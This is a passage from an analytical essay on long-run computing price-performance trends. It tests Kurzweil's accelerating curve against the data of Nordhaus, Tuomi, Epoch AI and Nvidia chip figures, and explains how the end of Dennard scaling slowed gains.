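Looking for acceleration after the break can separate the two explanations. Nordhaus's rates imply about 40 doublings between 1945 and 2005, an average of one every year and a half. At a constant pace, 27 of them would have come by 1985. Only 21 did, which left computing behind the constant pace by a factor of about 64. Growth therefore accelerated over the post-war period as a whole, but all of the acceleration came from the jump in the 1980s, and growth had been slowing until then.

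Nagy and colleagues expected the joined exponentials to predict poorly, because if a trend can change once, it is hard to know whether it will change again. Unlike Nordhaus, they did not treat the break as a technological revolution. Their objection to the model as a forecasting tool is fair, but it does not show that the acceleration was smooth. A history with two jumps in sixty years suggests that the growth rate may really be hard to predict.

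### Tuomi's objection and Kurzweil's reply

Tuomi argued in 2002 that chips had never followed a clean exponential. The number of transistors on Intel's processors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade after 1971. The doubling time was closer to 33 months after Intel introduced its 80386 family in the 1980s, and about 54 months in the Pentium families of the 1990s. Counts then rose sharply around 2000, largely because Intel had begun putting memory on the same piece of silicon as the processor. One Celeron processor of 1998 had 7.5 million transistors, and a version released a couple of months later had 19 million because it included added memory.

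Speed grew just as irregularly. The instructions per second of Intel's processors took somewhat more than three years to double in the first decade, and after 1982 they did not rise for about three and a half years. The quality-adjusted price of desktop computers halved about every 50 months between 1976 and 1989, every 28 months in the early 1990s and every 24 months in the late 1990s.

Tuomi also explained how a chart can hide such irregularities. A chip stays on sale for years, and most charts do not state which year they use. A 16-kilobit memory chip could be plotted at 1976, when it became available, or at 1983, when shipments were high and its production cost was presumably lowest. With a two-year doubling time, those seven years correspond to a factor of 11, so anyone free to choose the year for each chip can produce a fairly straight line.

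Tuomi's evidence is stronger against a constant 18-month doubling than against exponential growth in general. Starting from 2,250 transistors in 1971, an 18-month doubling time overshoots Intel's Pentium 4 of 2000 by 1.4 billion transistors. A two-year doubling time predicts about 52 million, and the chip had 42 million, which is a small error after a nearly 19,000-fold increase over 29 years. This is how Our World in Data's *Moore's Law* can report a doubling about every two years for more than half a century while Tuomi finds no regular doubling. Physics Today's *More on Moore's Law*, a letter that Tuomi cites, took a middle position, saying that the 18-month figure had failed by the end of the 1980s and that the doubling time in the 1990s was closer to two years.

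The measures Tuomi assembled also show opposite trends. Growth in transistor counts slowed for two decades, while the fall in computer prices sped up. The price data are some evidence for acceleration, though he did not treat them that way.

Kurzweil replied to Tuomi in 2003 by comparing two computers he had used. The machine he worked on at MIT in 1967 ran a quarter of a million instructions per second and cost several million dollars. A computer he had bought recently ran a billion and cost $2,000. Kurzweil wrote that if Tuomi were right, he would have to conclude that these computers "never really existed". He added that he admired Tuomi's tenacity in trying to prove that information technology was "flat (i.e., linear)".

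Tuomi disputed the shape of computing's progress, but he had not said it was linear. Muehlhauser and Rieber, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, trace the disagreement to the word "exponential", which Tuomi used strictly and Kurzweil very loosely. Kurzweil's example supports their reading. If the MIT machine cost $4 million, price-performance rose eight million-fold in 36 years, or about 23 doublings, before adjusting for inflation. That is a very high average rate, but the example can't show whether progress followed a straight line, a smooth curve or a series of jumps, because all three can pass through the same two points.

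Kurzweil's loose usage also covered more than price-performance. He wrote in 2005 that "every aspect of information and information technology is growing at an exponential pace." Muehlhauser and Rieber offer memory chips as a counterexample: their capacity quadrupled every three years for two decades, but from 1998 it doubled only every two years. They doubt that Kurzweil meant the sentence literally, since he knew that some measures, such as clock speed, had stopped growing exponentially.

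Tuomi's standard has the opposite fault of being too strict. Every real data series fluctuates, and fluctuations refute an exponential trend only if they are larger or more persistent than chance would produce. Nagy and colleagues ran that kind of test and also rejected the plain exponential, but because growth accelerated over a century, not because it was irregular over a few years.

### How far can the data be trusted?

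The long studies share much of their data, so their findings are not fully independent. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) found that an earlier version of Nordhaus's study took many of its figures from Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, and that Koh and Magee's computing data also came largely from Moravec. Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom used a different collection, compiled by John McCallum, and also found a slowdown in the 1970s and 1980s followed by faster growth. But Nordhaus's 2007 paper drew on McCallum's collection too.

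Estimates differ most for the years before 1945. Kurzweil's doubling time of three years between 1910 and 1950 implies 13 doublings in that period, while Nordhaus's fitted rates imply fewer than four. Using data extended by Muehlhauser and Rieber, AI Impacts estimated a tenfold gain every 20 years, or a doubling every six years, for roughly the half-century before 1940. The early evidence is thin. Nordhaus found performance figures for 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered both performance and price reasonably reliable for only 12, and estimates for the same early machine could differ threefold.

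Errors of that size would not remove the break. A threefold mistake at one end of a fifty-year stretch changes the annual rate by about two percentage points, and the rate jumped by about 45 points in the 1940s. But such errors do affect the shape of the curve before the break. If price-performance was already doubling every three to six years, as the other data sets suggest, the 1940s look more like one stage in a gradual acceleration. If price-performance was hardly improving, the 1940s look like the start of a new technology, and the preceding decades contain no useful information about its growth rate.

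The mix of machines also changes over time. In Nordhaus's data, the median computer of the 1980s had half the memory of the median computer of the 1970s. Memory was getting cheaper throughout, so this was probably because small personal computers had displaced larger machines in the sample. That shift would make the growth in speed look slower than it was (only 8% a year between those two medians). It distorts price-performance less, because the small machines were also cheap, and the slowdown appears there too. Series that include only record-setting machines avoid the problem with medians, but the fastest machines are supercomputers, which are often poor value, so the records for speed and for speed per dollar can belong to very different machines. An IBM supercomputer sold in 2002 cost about 34 times as much per unit of speed as a Dell personal computer of 2004.

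The choice of dates matters more than any of this. The table splits several periods in half and shows the average of Nordhaus's rates for each half.

| Periods compared | Doubling time in the earlier period | Doubling time in the later period |
|---|---|---|
| 1905–1955 and 1955–2005 | 7.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 1945–1975 and 1975–2005 | 1.7 years | 1.3 years |
| 1945–1965 and 1965–1985 | 1.6 years | 2.4 years |
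| 1985–1995 and 1995–2005 | 0.9 years | 1.1 years |

Whether computing sped up depends on the period measured. Data from 1905 onward show dramatic acceleration, and data from 1945 onward show a little, but data from 1945 to 1985 show a slowdown. One reason to start in 1945 is that machines recognisable as computers first appeared then. But Kurzweil's claim is about progress across different technologies, which is a reason to start earlier. Any claim of acceleration that holds only for the earlier start depends on comparing adding machines with computers.

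Benchmarks could in principle create a false acceleration. Both of Nordhaus's jumps fall close to a change in his measure of speed. He stopped relying on addition time around 1944, and the first of his modern benchmarks covers machines from 1984. Different benchmarks also give different rates. When Nordhaus compared two of them on the same 30 personal computers over 11 months, performance per dollar improved 38% a year on one and 24% on the other. Over the decade from 1992, the measured improvement was 52% a year on one commercial benchmark and 62% on his own index.

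Differences of 10 or 14 points are enough to blur the contrast between decades such as the 1950s and the 1990s, but they are much smaller than the two jumps of 45 and 53 points. Clock speed, which can be measured without a benchmark, also began growing faster both times. In the median machine, its growth rose from 3% a year up to the 1930s to 44% from then to the 1940s, and from 4% between the 1970s and 1980s to 30% between the 1980s and 1990s. To check the whole chain, Nordhaus had a colleague run a hundred billion multiplications and a trillion additions on a Dell computer. The machine was 470 billion times as fast as a person by this test, and 410 billion times as fast by the chained index. The two results are close, though the test covers only simple arithmetic and only the two ends of the chain.

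Two biases of unknown size remain, and they have opposite effects. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) points out that manufacturers often tune their computers to the benchmarks before publishing results. This exaggerates recent progress. The organisation behind one of the main benchmarks had to revise it in 1992, partly because companies had learned to write software that did well on its test programs. But Nordhaus argued that his index probably understates progress, because early machines could not perform most of today's tasks at any price.

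### Choosing a curve by how well it fits

The curves that Nagy and colleagues tried all lie close together over the years that have data, but diverge sharply soon afterwards. The forecast therefore depends on the choice of curve, which the data hardly constrain. Other sources fit different curves to similar records. *Moore's Law over 125 years* (2023), an investor's blog post, treats the growth of computing as a pure exponential that the world wars did not meaningfully affect, although Nordhaus put his main break in the middle of one of them. The abstract reproduced in *Moores Law and Bigger Chips Again* (2021) reports that the density of Intel's chips between 1959 and 2013 fits an S-curve with two stages.

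Dividing a record into segments gives an author even more freedom. Nagy and colleagues quote the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning that you can tell any story you like by choosing the segments after the fact, so they had an algorithm pick the date of the break. Nordhaus placed the joints of his spline at round intervals, so the jump in 1985 could have happened a few years earlier or later. When he divided the post-war years at 1980 instead, he got 37% a year before and 64% after, with no sign of the slowdown.

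Nordhaus's data show that a trend can fit the past well and still give a bad forecast. Suppose a forecaster in 1985 had known all of his rates up to that year. Extending the latest one, 22%, would have given a 75-fold improvement in price-performance by 2005, and extending the average since 1945 would have given about 1,400-fold. The actual improvement was about 740,000-fold. Progress was faster than either forecast, which is consistent with Kurzweil's view that it accelerates, but nothing in the previous forty years of data indicated the speedup. A forecaster who then extended the 74% rate of the following decade would have overestimated later progress.

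Nagy and colleagues said that fits of this kind are unreliable, even with a penalty for extra parameters, because the curve is tested on the same data used to fit it. The remedy is to fit the curve to the earlier part of a record and score its predictions on the rest, which they had begun doing for a wide range of technologies.

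## What has hardware done since the accelerating models were published?

Computing has become much cheaper since 2001, but it has fallen far behind the curve Kurzweil fitted that year. The curve predicted several hundred times as much computing per dollar at the end of 2025 as buyers of AI chips actually got. A constant doubling time of 18 months, starting from Kurzweil's value for 2000, comes much closer to the actual figure. AI chips have improved faster than ordinary processors, but the headline figures for them overstate the gain because the operations they count have become simpler over time.

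The years since 2001 provide the kind of test that Nagy and colleagues favoured, because Kurzweil fitted his formula to earlier machines.

### Kurzweil's curve in numbers

The formula that Kurzweil fitted gives the calculations per second (cps) that $1,000 buys:

log₁₀(cps per $1,000) = 6.00 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

Each increase of 1 on the left is a tenfold increase. The first term on the right is 6 in 1900 and 20.4 in 2000, so the result is −5 in 1900 and 9.4 in 2000. Differentiating gives a growth rate of 0.0122 times the first term, in orders of magnitude per year, which is 0.25 in 2000. A doubling is 0.301 orders of magnitude, so the doubling time in 2000 was 0.301/0.25, or 1.2 years.

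| Year | log₁₀ of cps per $1,000 | Cps per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | −5.0 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 9.4 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 16.0 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 0.9 years |
| 2026 | 17.0 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 0.9 years |

The doubling time shortens only slightly after 2000, but the effect accumulates. If the doubling time had stayed at 1.2 years, $1,000 would buy about 8 × 10¹⁵ cps at the start of 2026, a fourteenth of what the curve gives.

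Kurzweil soon became more cautious. His 2001 formula gives 2026 as the year when $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second, but his 2005 book put this in the early 2030s, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*.

### What counts as a calculation?

A chip can do more calculations per second when the numbers are shorter. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits, while an 8-bit number can take only 256 different values and a 4-bit number only 16. Neural networks tolerate such coarse rounding well, so AI chips increasingly use short formats. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that halving the number of bits usually doubles the calculations per second. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many calculations in parallel. It was designed for drawing images and is now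 the standard hardware for AI.

Manufacturers can double the figure again by assuming sparse data. Since 2020, Nvidia's AI chips have been able to skip some multiplications by zero, but only when at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero. Figures that don't assume sparsity are called dense.

Both problems affect a table of chip prices in *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a forum post that defends Kurzweil's curve. The post labels its figures for two consumer graphics cards, AMD's RX 7600 and Nvidia's RTX 4090, as 8-bit. But its text gives the AMD figure as 32-bit single precision, and a commenter pointed out that the Nvidia figure also left out the card's faster low-precision circuits. The commenter also noted that the figures for Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, seemed to be for sparse data. The table below corrects these entries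 and keeps the post's prices.

| Chip (2023) | Operation | Price | Operations per second per $1,000 | Kurzweil's curve is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD RX 7600 | 32-bit | $270 | 8.0 × 10¹³ | 135 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 32-bit | $1,600 | 5.2 × 10¹³ | 210 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 8-bit, dense | $1,600 | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 26 |
| Google TPU v5e | 8-bit | $4,730 (estimate) | 8.3 × 10¹³ | 130 |
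| Nvidia H100 | 16-bit, dense | $30,603 | 3.2 × 10¹³ | 330 |
| Nvidia H100 | 8-bit, dense | $30,603 | 6.5 × 10¹³ | 170 |

The RTX 4090's rated speed ranges from 83 trillion operations per second (32-bit) to 1,321 trillion (8-bit, sparse), a factor of 16, or four doublings. Comparing an old chip's 32-bit figure with a new chip's sparse 8-bit figure therefore adds four doublings that come from the change of measure rather than from better hardware.

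The post adds the RX 7600 to Kurzweil's chart and concludes that it is on trend, although the 2001 formula predicts a value 135 times as high. A chart that starts in 1900 covers about 20 orders of magnitude, so a hundredfold shortfall takes up only a tenth of its height and is easy to miss.

The author expected price-performance to improve roughly 1,000-fold by 2030, compared with tenfold under ordinary exponential growth, but warned that these numbers were rough. Kurzweil's formula gives about 260-fold from 2023 to 2030. The author also argues that ten-year exponential forecasts made in the past century would have been "consistently wrong" and always too low. Nordhaus's data contradict this, because they show that progress slowed between the 1950s and the early 1980s.

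A former chip designer replied to the post with a check based on a list of the cheapest hardware of each period. Performance per dollar rose 100-fold in the six years from 1997 to 2003, and the next two 100-fold rises took nine and 11 years. The doubling times for the three periods were 0.9, 1.4 and 1.7 years. The list mixes different machines and ways of measuring speed, so the exact values are uncertain, but the doubling time grew, whereas the accelerating models predicted it would shrink.

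### Kurzweil's own later figures

Kurzweil's newer data also fall short of the 2001 curve. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) wrote that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing, after inflation, as it had in 2005. His chart runs to 2023 and shows the best price-performance achieved. The table compares his figure with what several growth rules would have predicted for those 18 years.

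| Growth from 2005 to 2023 | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Kurzweil's 2001 curve | 220,000-fold |
| The curve's growth rate in 2005, held constant | 60,000-fold |
| Kurzweil's reported improvement | 11,200-fold |
| Doubling every 18 months | 4,100-fold |
| Doubling every two years | 512-fold |

Progress was faster than an 18-month doubling time but fell short of the curve by a factor of 20. It was also slower than the curve's rate in 2005, so a lack of further acceleration explains only part of the shortfall. This comparison is fairer to Kurzweil than one of absolute speeds, because any constant factor in his definition of a calculation cancels out.

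The 11,200-fold rise implies a doubling time of 16 months, which is also the figure Kurzweil gives in the book. He describes the trend as a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic chart. In a radio interview, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he called it "an absolutely straight line".

In 2001, Kurzweil stressed that his machines formed an upward curve rather than a straight line, and treated that bend as the main discovery. The new chart starts in 1939, so it omits the slow early decades that produced much of the bend. The book still says that progress "has continued to accelerate", but its chart supports only Kurzweil's first claim, that exponential growth continues from one technology to the next.

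Kurzweil told Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity* that a dollar bought 0.000007 calculations per second (cps) at the start of the chart and 130 billion at its end, on a recent Google computer. That is 54 doublings in 84 years, or an average of one every 19 months. The Google figure equals 1.3 × 10¹⁴ cps for $1,000, about an eightieth of what his 2001 curve gives for 2023.

In a TED talk transcribed by The Singju Post, Kurzweil added a newer Nvidia chip at half a trillion calculations per second but didn't specify the number format. Nvidia's 2024 B200 would reach that figure per dollar if it cost $40,000 and the count used 4-bit operations on sparse data. If that is how he got the figure, much of the apparent jump from the Google computer may come from counting an easier operation.

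### What buyers got at the end of 2025

Epoch AI estimated the combined performance of all the AI chips sold in each quarter, covering 24 chip models, and divided it by the money spent on them. This avoids relying on a list of record-setting chips, which can give a misleading picture of what most buyers pay. To compare chips across number formats, Epoch AI multiplied each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so an 8-bit operation counts as eight bit-operations.

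By the end of 2025, the average dollar bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second. At that rate, $1,000 bought 1.4 × 10¹⁵, or about 1.75 × 10¹⁴ eight-bit operations per second. Google's TPU v6e, the best chip for the money, delivered 3.6 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar, or 4.5 × 10¹⁴ eight-bit operations per second for $1,000.

| | 2023 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's curve | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ |
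| Doubling every 18 months from 2000 | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Doubling every 24 months from 2000 | 7.3 × 10¹² | 2.1 × 10¹³ |
| Actual | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ (Kurzweil's Google computer) | 1.75 × 10¹⁴ (average, 8-bit) |

All figures are calculations per second for $1,000, and both steady lines start from the curve's value for 2000. The average purchase at the end of 2025 fell short of the curve by a factor of about 630. It matched the curve's value for mid-2017, so hardware was more than eight years behind. Even the TPU v6e fell short by a factor of about 240.

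Projections with a fixed doubling time fit much better than the accelerating models. The 18-month projection is 2.4 times too high for the average purchase and about right for the best chip, while the 24-month projection is too low for the average purchase by a factor of eight. Measured from Kurzweil's starting point, the average purchase implies a doubling about every 19 months.

Several adjustments would change these factors, but none comes close to removing the gap:

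- Kurzweil wrote in dollars of around 2000, and American consumer prices have nearly doubled since then. Correcting for this cuts the shortfall from 630 to about 340.
- The price of a chip includes the seller's profit, and Nvidia's margins are high. Epoch AI priced Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, which makes them look cheaper than they would be to an outside buyer.
- Nvidia's B300 does 4-bit arithmetic about three times as fast as 8-bit, where the usual ratio is two. If Epoch AI used the 4-bit peak for the GB300, which is built on the same chip, the average number of true 8-bit operations was about a fifth lower than the conversion above suggests.
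- All these figures are theoretical peaks, and real programs run slower.

Epoch AI found that performance per dollar had grown by about 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, the average purchase would provide 10¹⁷ eight-bit operations per second for $1,000 in about 2041. To reach that level by 2032, in line with Kurzweil's more cautious 2005 book, the doubling time would have to fall immediately to about eight months.

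### Does the neural-net assumption close the gap?

Kurzweil's curve is harder to test because, as he noted in his essay, the data for 2000 and later assume "neural net connection calculations", the simple operations needed to imitate connections between brain cells. He expected these to be at least 100 times cheaper than an ordinary Pentium processor's calculations, particularly on hardware that combined digital control with analog electronics. He equated this factor with about six years of progress. The printed formula has no jump in 2000, though, so it isn't clear how the factor entered the curve.

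If the curve counts neural-net operations, the right comparison is with the low-precision operations of AI chips, because those chips are designed for neural networks. In that case, the 630-fold shortfall stands. Using 16-bit operations would double it, and 4-bit operations would halve it.

The other option is to divide the curve by 100 and compare it with conventional calculations. That gives 1.1 × 10¹⁴ for 2023, close to the RX 7600's 8.0 × 10¹³ in 32-bit arithmetic, which may be why the card looked on trend. But the lowered curve is too low for 2003. It gives about 145 million cps per $1,000, while the computer Kurzweil described that year in his reply to Tuomi ran 500 million instructions per second per $1,000. Real machines were therefore above the lowered curve in 2003 and slightly below it by 2023. Dividing the curve by a constant does not change its growth rate, which is too high.

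Kurzweil was right that hardware built for neural networks would be much cheaper per operation, though by less than he assumed. The RTX 4090 does eight times as many dense 8-bit operations per second as general-purpose 32-bit ones, and the H100 does about 30 times as many. Engineers achieved this with digital circuits and numbers with fewer bits, rather than the analog electronics he had in mind.

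### The slowdown in ordinary processors

Coyle and Hampton's *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023) has the most complete data on central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run most computers. They extended Nordhaus's work with scores from a family of industry benchmarks based on real applications, which they matched to chip prices. Like Nordhaus, they fitted a spline, with joints at 2005 and 2015.

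Their table gives annual cost declines as percentages, but these are base-10 logarithms multiplied by 100. A "19.5%" decline is 0.195 orders of magnitude, so the cost fell by 36% in a year. The table below gives their rates in orders of magnitude per year, with the doubling times of price-performance in brackets. Kurzweil's curve rises by 0.25 orders of magnitude per year in 2000 and 0.33 in 2022.

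| | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs | 0.195 (1.5 years) | 0.090 (3.4 years) | 0.014 (21 years) |
| GPUs, 32-bit | no data | 0.142 (2.1 years), from 2006 | 0.081 (3.7 years) |
| CPUs and GPUs, weighted as in the top 500 supercomputers | 0.191 (1.6 years) | 0.101 (3.0 years) | 0.059 (5.1 years) |
| CPUs and GPUs, with rapid adoption of GPUs | 0.195 (1.5 years) | 0.090 (3.3 years) | 0.083 (3.6 years) |

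The CPU figures average four benchmarks that give very different results. Two measure how quickly a computer finishes one task, and two measure how many tasks it completes in a given time. Modern processors do better on the second kind because they have many cores working in parallel. On those benchmarks, costs fell by about 0.25 orders of magnitude a year from 2000 to 2005, which matched Kurzweil's curve for its first five years. The rate then dropped to about 0.11 and, after 2015, to about 0.05.

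The near-standstill after 2015 is partly due to one unusual series, a single-task benchmark by which the cost of computing rose. Without it, the average decline is 0.039 orders of magnitude a year, a doubling time of nearly eight years, which is still a severe slowdown. From 2000 to 2022, the cost of CPU computing fell by about two orders of magnitude, while Kurzweil's curve rises by more than six.

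Switching from CPUs to GPUs made up for some of this slowdown. Coyle and Hampton had no data on how much computing each type did, so the combined rates depend on their assumptions. Even when they assumed that GPUs grew to half of all use by 2022, computing improved less than half as fast after 2015 as it had between 2000 and 2005.

Other studies of GPUs from those years agree fairly well. AI Impacts (2017) found that the price of the cheapest 32-bit computing was falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years, compared with every four years over the previous quarter-century. It found no sign of further slowing between 2011 and 2017. In a 2022 study of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, Epoch AI found that 32-bit performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. For the 26 models that AI researchers commonly used, it doubled every 2.07 years, but with so few chips the difference could easily be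 due to chance.

### Huang's law and the gains of AI chips

Nvidia advertises a much faster pace. Huang's law, named after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is the claim that the performance of GPUs for AI more than doubles every two years. In Huang's original version, performance rose 25-fold every five years, a doubling time of 1.08 years. In 2024 he claimed a 1,000-fold gain in eight years, a doubling time of 0.8 years, which would be even faster than Kurzweil's curve.

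Del Sozzo and colleagues trace the thousandfold gain to a comparison of two chips. The P100 of 2016 did 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The B200 of 2024 does 20,000 trillion, but these are 4-bit operations on sparse data. Going from 16 bits to 4 normally quadruples the speed, and sparsity doubles it again. Without these two changes, the gain is about 130-fold, or seven doublings instead of ten. Huang's law also doesn't account for price.

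Most of these studies compare peak speeds, so what they include makes a large difference. Del Sozzo and colleagues collected data on 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025 and fitted a separate trend to each format:

| Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | Doubling time | Doubling time per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations, dense | 1.43 years | 2.0 years |
| 32-bit operations, dense | 1.67 years | 2.5 years |
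| Memory size | 3.3 years | 8 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.4 years | 9 years |

Performance per dollar grew more slowly than performance because launch prices doubled about every five years. Adjusting the per-dollar figures for inflation would shorten their doubling times a little. These figures are less certain than the performance figures, because Nvidia rarely publishes prices for these chips and about a third of the GPUs had to be left out.

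Much of the growth came from tensor cores, specialized circuits for multiplying and adding small blocks of numbers, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. The first version multiplied two 4 × 4 blocks of 16-bit numbers and added a third, performing 64 multiplications and additions in a single clock cycle. Neural network computation consists largely of such operations, so the gain for AI was large. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that 16-bit hardware and tensor cores together raised 16-bit performance about tenfold.

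The "16-bit" and "32-bit" trends also each mix number formats. Nvidia's data-centre chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used their 32-bit speeds for the earlier years. The later switch to 16-bit speeds accounts for about one of the 12 or 13 doublings in the 16-bit trend. From 2020 on, their 32-bit figures come from tensor cores that use the TF32 format, which keeps fewer significant digits than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

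This explains why estimates of the same trend differ so widely. A 2019 analysis summarized by Epoch AI found that GPU performance per dollar doubled every 4.4 years for 32-bit operations, every 3.0 years for 16-bit operations, and every 1.8 years for 16-bit operations that combine a multiplication with an addition. Epoch AI distrusted the last figure, which was based on nine data points. Its later studies measure ordinary and tensor-core performance separately and show performance per dollar growing 30% a year for both 16-bit and 32-bit operations. Del Sozzo and colleagues combine the two kinds of core, arguing that they compete for space on the same chip. They find nearly the same growth for 32-bit operations, 31% a year, but 41% for 16-bit operations, where tensor cores have contributed for longest.

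Peak speed is also becoming a worse guide to what a chip can do, because data must reach the circuits before they can work on it. In these trends, the number of 16-bit operations a chip can perform for each byte it reads from memory grew by 32.5% a year, or about 160-fold over 18 years. Programs that reuse each number many times can benefit from the extra speed. For programs limited by memory bandwidth, performance per dollar doubles only about every nine years (last row of the table).

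### How much of the recent speed-up is acceleration?

The apparent acceleration in AI hardware could be entirely due to a change in what is measured. GPU performance per dollar doubled every 3.7 years from 2015 to 2022 in Coyle and Hampton's data, and every 1.7 years since 2023 according to Epoch AI. The first figure covers ordinary 32-bit operations on all kinds of GPU, while the second covers tensor cores and other specialised circuits in chips bought for AI.

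Following one measure over a longer period is a better test of whether growth is accelerating. In Epoch AI's data, performance per dollar rose 37-fold over the nine years from Nvidia's P100 to its GB300. It doubled every 1.7 years on average, the same rate as since 2023. AI chips have improved quickly, but these figures show no sign that the growth rate was rising.

The period since 2023 is also too short to show a trend in the growth rate. Epoch AI's range for annual growth is 36% to 66%, or doubling times from 2.3 years down to 1.4. Price-performance grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation (the GB200 and GB300) took over most spending. Both rates reflect where buyers were in a product cycle. A forecaster using only the first half of the period would have concluded that progress had almost stopped, or, using only the second half,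 that it had returned to Kurzweil's curve.

Changes in what customers bought had a smaller effect. In 2024, part of the spending went to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made to comply with American export rules. It offered a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Leaving it out raises the average for the second quarter of 2024 by about 8%, so the end of H20 sales in 2025 explains little of the doubling.

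Specialisation explains much more. If tensor cores raised performance between fivefold and tenfold after the P100, they supplied roughly half the doublings in the 37-fold gain. The remaining four- to sevenfold improvement over nine years means that performance doubled every three to five years, in line with the 3.7 years that Coyle and Hampton found for 32-bit GPU computing. That slower rate is probably the better estimate of how fast the underlying hardware has improved.

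The gains from specialisation help anyone who trains neural networks, but they do not extend to all computing. On Nvidia's top chips, speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which many scientific simulations need, peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since, because the company now uses the space for other circuits. Designers also cannot keep shortening numbers, since two more halvings would take them from 4 bits to 1. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that the trend can continue.

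Kurzweil's theory predicts that a new technology will take over when an old one slows down, and the record since 2001 supports this, with specialised AI chips taking over as CPUs slowed. But AI chips have brought the doubling time back only to about 1.7 years, slightly longer than the 1.5 years for CPUs between 2000 and 2005. The growth rate can keep rising only if each new technology improves faster than the last one did at its best, which AI chips have not done.

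## Why did the growth rate stop rising?

The growth rate of computing stopped rising mainly because engineers could no longer lower the voltage of transistors as they shrank them. Until the early 2000s, each generation of chips had smaller transistors that also switched faster and used less energy. Once voltages levelled off, heat limited how much work a chip could do. Economics was also an obstacle, because each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip took more research than the one before.

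### Dennard scaling

A transistor switches on when the voltage on its control terminal, the gate, passes a threshold. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974), Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues worked out what happens if engineers divide all of a transistor's dimensions and voltages by the same factor, κ. Typically, κ has been about 1.4 per chip generation.

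| Quantity | Changes by a factor of | With κ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Length, width and thickness | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Voltage | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Switching time | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Area | 1/κ² | 0.51 |
| Energy per switch | 1/κ³ | 0.36 |
| Power per unit of chip area | 1 | 1 |

The energy falls by a factor of κ³ because it is proportional to CV², where V is the voltage and C is the capacitance, the charge needed to raise the voltage by one volt. Capacitance falls by a factor of κ and the square of the voltage by κ². With κ = 1.4, a chip of the same size can hold twice as many transistors, each switching 1.4 times as often, so it does about 2.8 times (κ³) as much work per second without using more power. Dennard and colleagues tested the rule with κ = 5 by building transistors with channels one micrometre long instead of five, and the measurements closely matched the predictions.

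The resulting growth rate of computing power depended on how often a new generation arrived. Bohr (2007) reports in *A 30 Year Retrospective on Dennard's MOSFET Scaling Paper* that generations came about every three years in the 1970s and 1980s, and later every two. With a 2.8-fold gain per generation, the shorter cycle alone cuts the doubling time from two years to 16 months. It may therefore explain some of the speed-up that Nordhaus measured after 1985.

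### Why voltages stopped falling

Dennard and colleagues noted one property that does not scale. Heat gives the electrons in a transistor a range of energies, so a few get through even when the transistor is off. This leakage depends on how the threshold voltage compares with kT/q, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and q is the charge of an electron. At room temperature, kT/q is about 26 millivolts, however small the transistor is.

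Leakage grows about tenfold for every 100 millivolts that engineers lower the threshold, according to the National Research Council. Thresholds were once around 800 millivolts. Halving that multiplies leakage by 10,000, but leakage had started so low that it still hardly mattered. By the 90-nanometre generation of the early 2000s, leakage was using a noticeable share of a chip's power. Chipmakers then largely stopped lowering the threshold. They also had to keep the supply voltage up, because a transistor's speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold.

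*Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, shows that supply voltage abruptly stopped falling in proportion to the size of a chip's smallest features. From the mid-1990s to the 130-nanometre generation, the ratio had stayed at about 10 volts per micrometre. At that ratio, a 22-nanometre chip would run at 0.22 volts. Processors still run at roughly 0.7 volts, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023).

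A second kind of leakage, through the insulating layer under the gate, became a problem once that layer was thinner than about seven atoms, according to Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026). Chipmakers dealt with it in 2007 by switching to a hafnium-based insulator. In the 2010s, transistors with a raised, fin-shaped channel cut leakage much further. These inventions let transistors keep shrinking but did not remove the thermal limit. Even an ideal transistor of this type needs 60 millivolts for each tenfold reduction in leakage at room temperature.

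With a fixed voltage, the energy per switch falls only by a factor of κ in each generation. The work a chip can do on a fixed power budget then grows 1.4 times per generation instead of 2.8 times. With a new generation every two years, the doubling time for that work rises from 16 months to four years. Designers made up part of the loss in other ways. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 and every 2.7 years since then.

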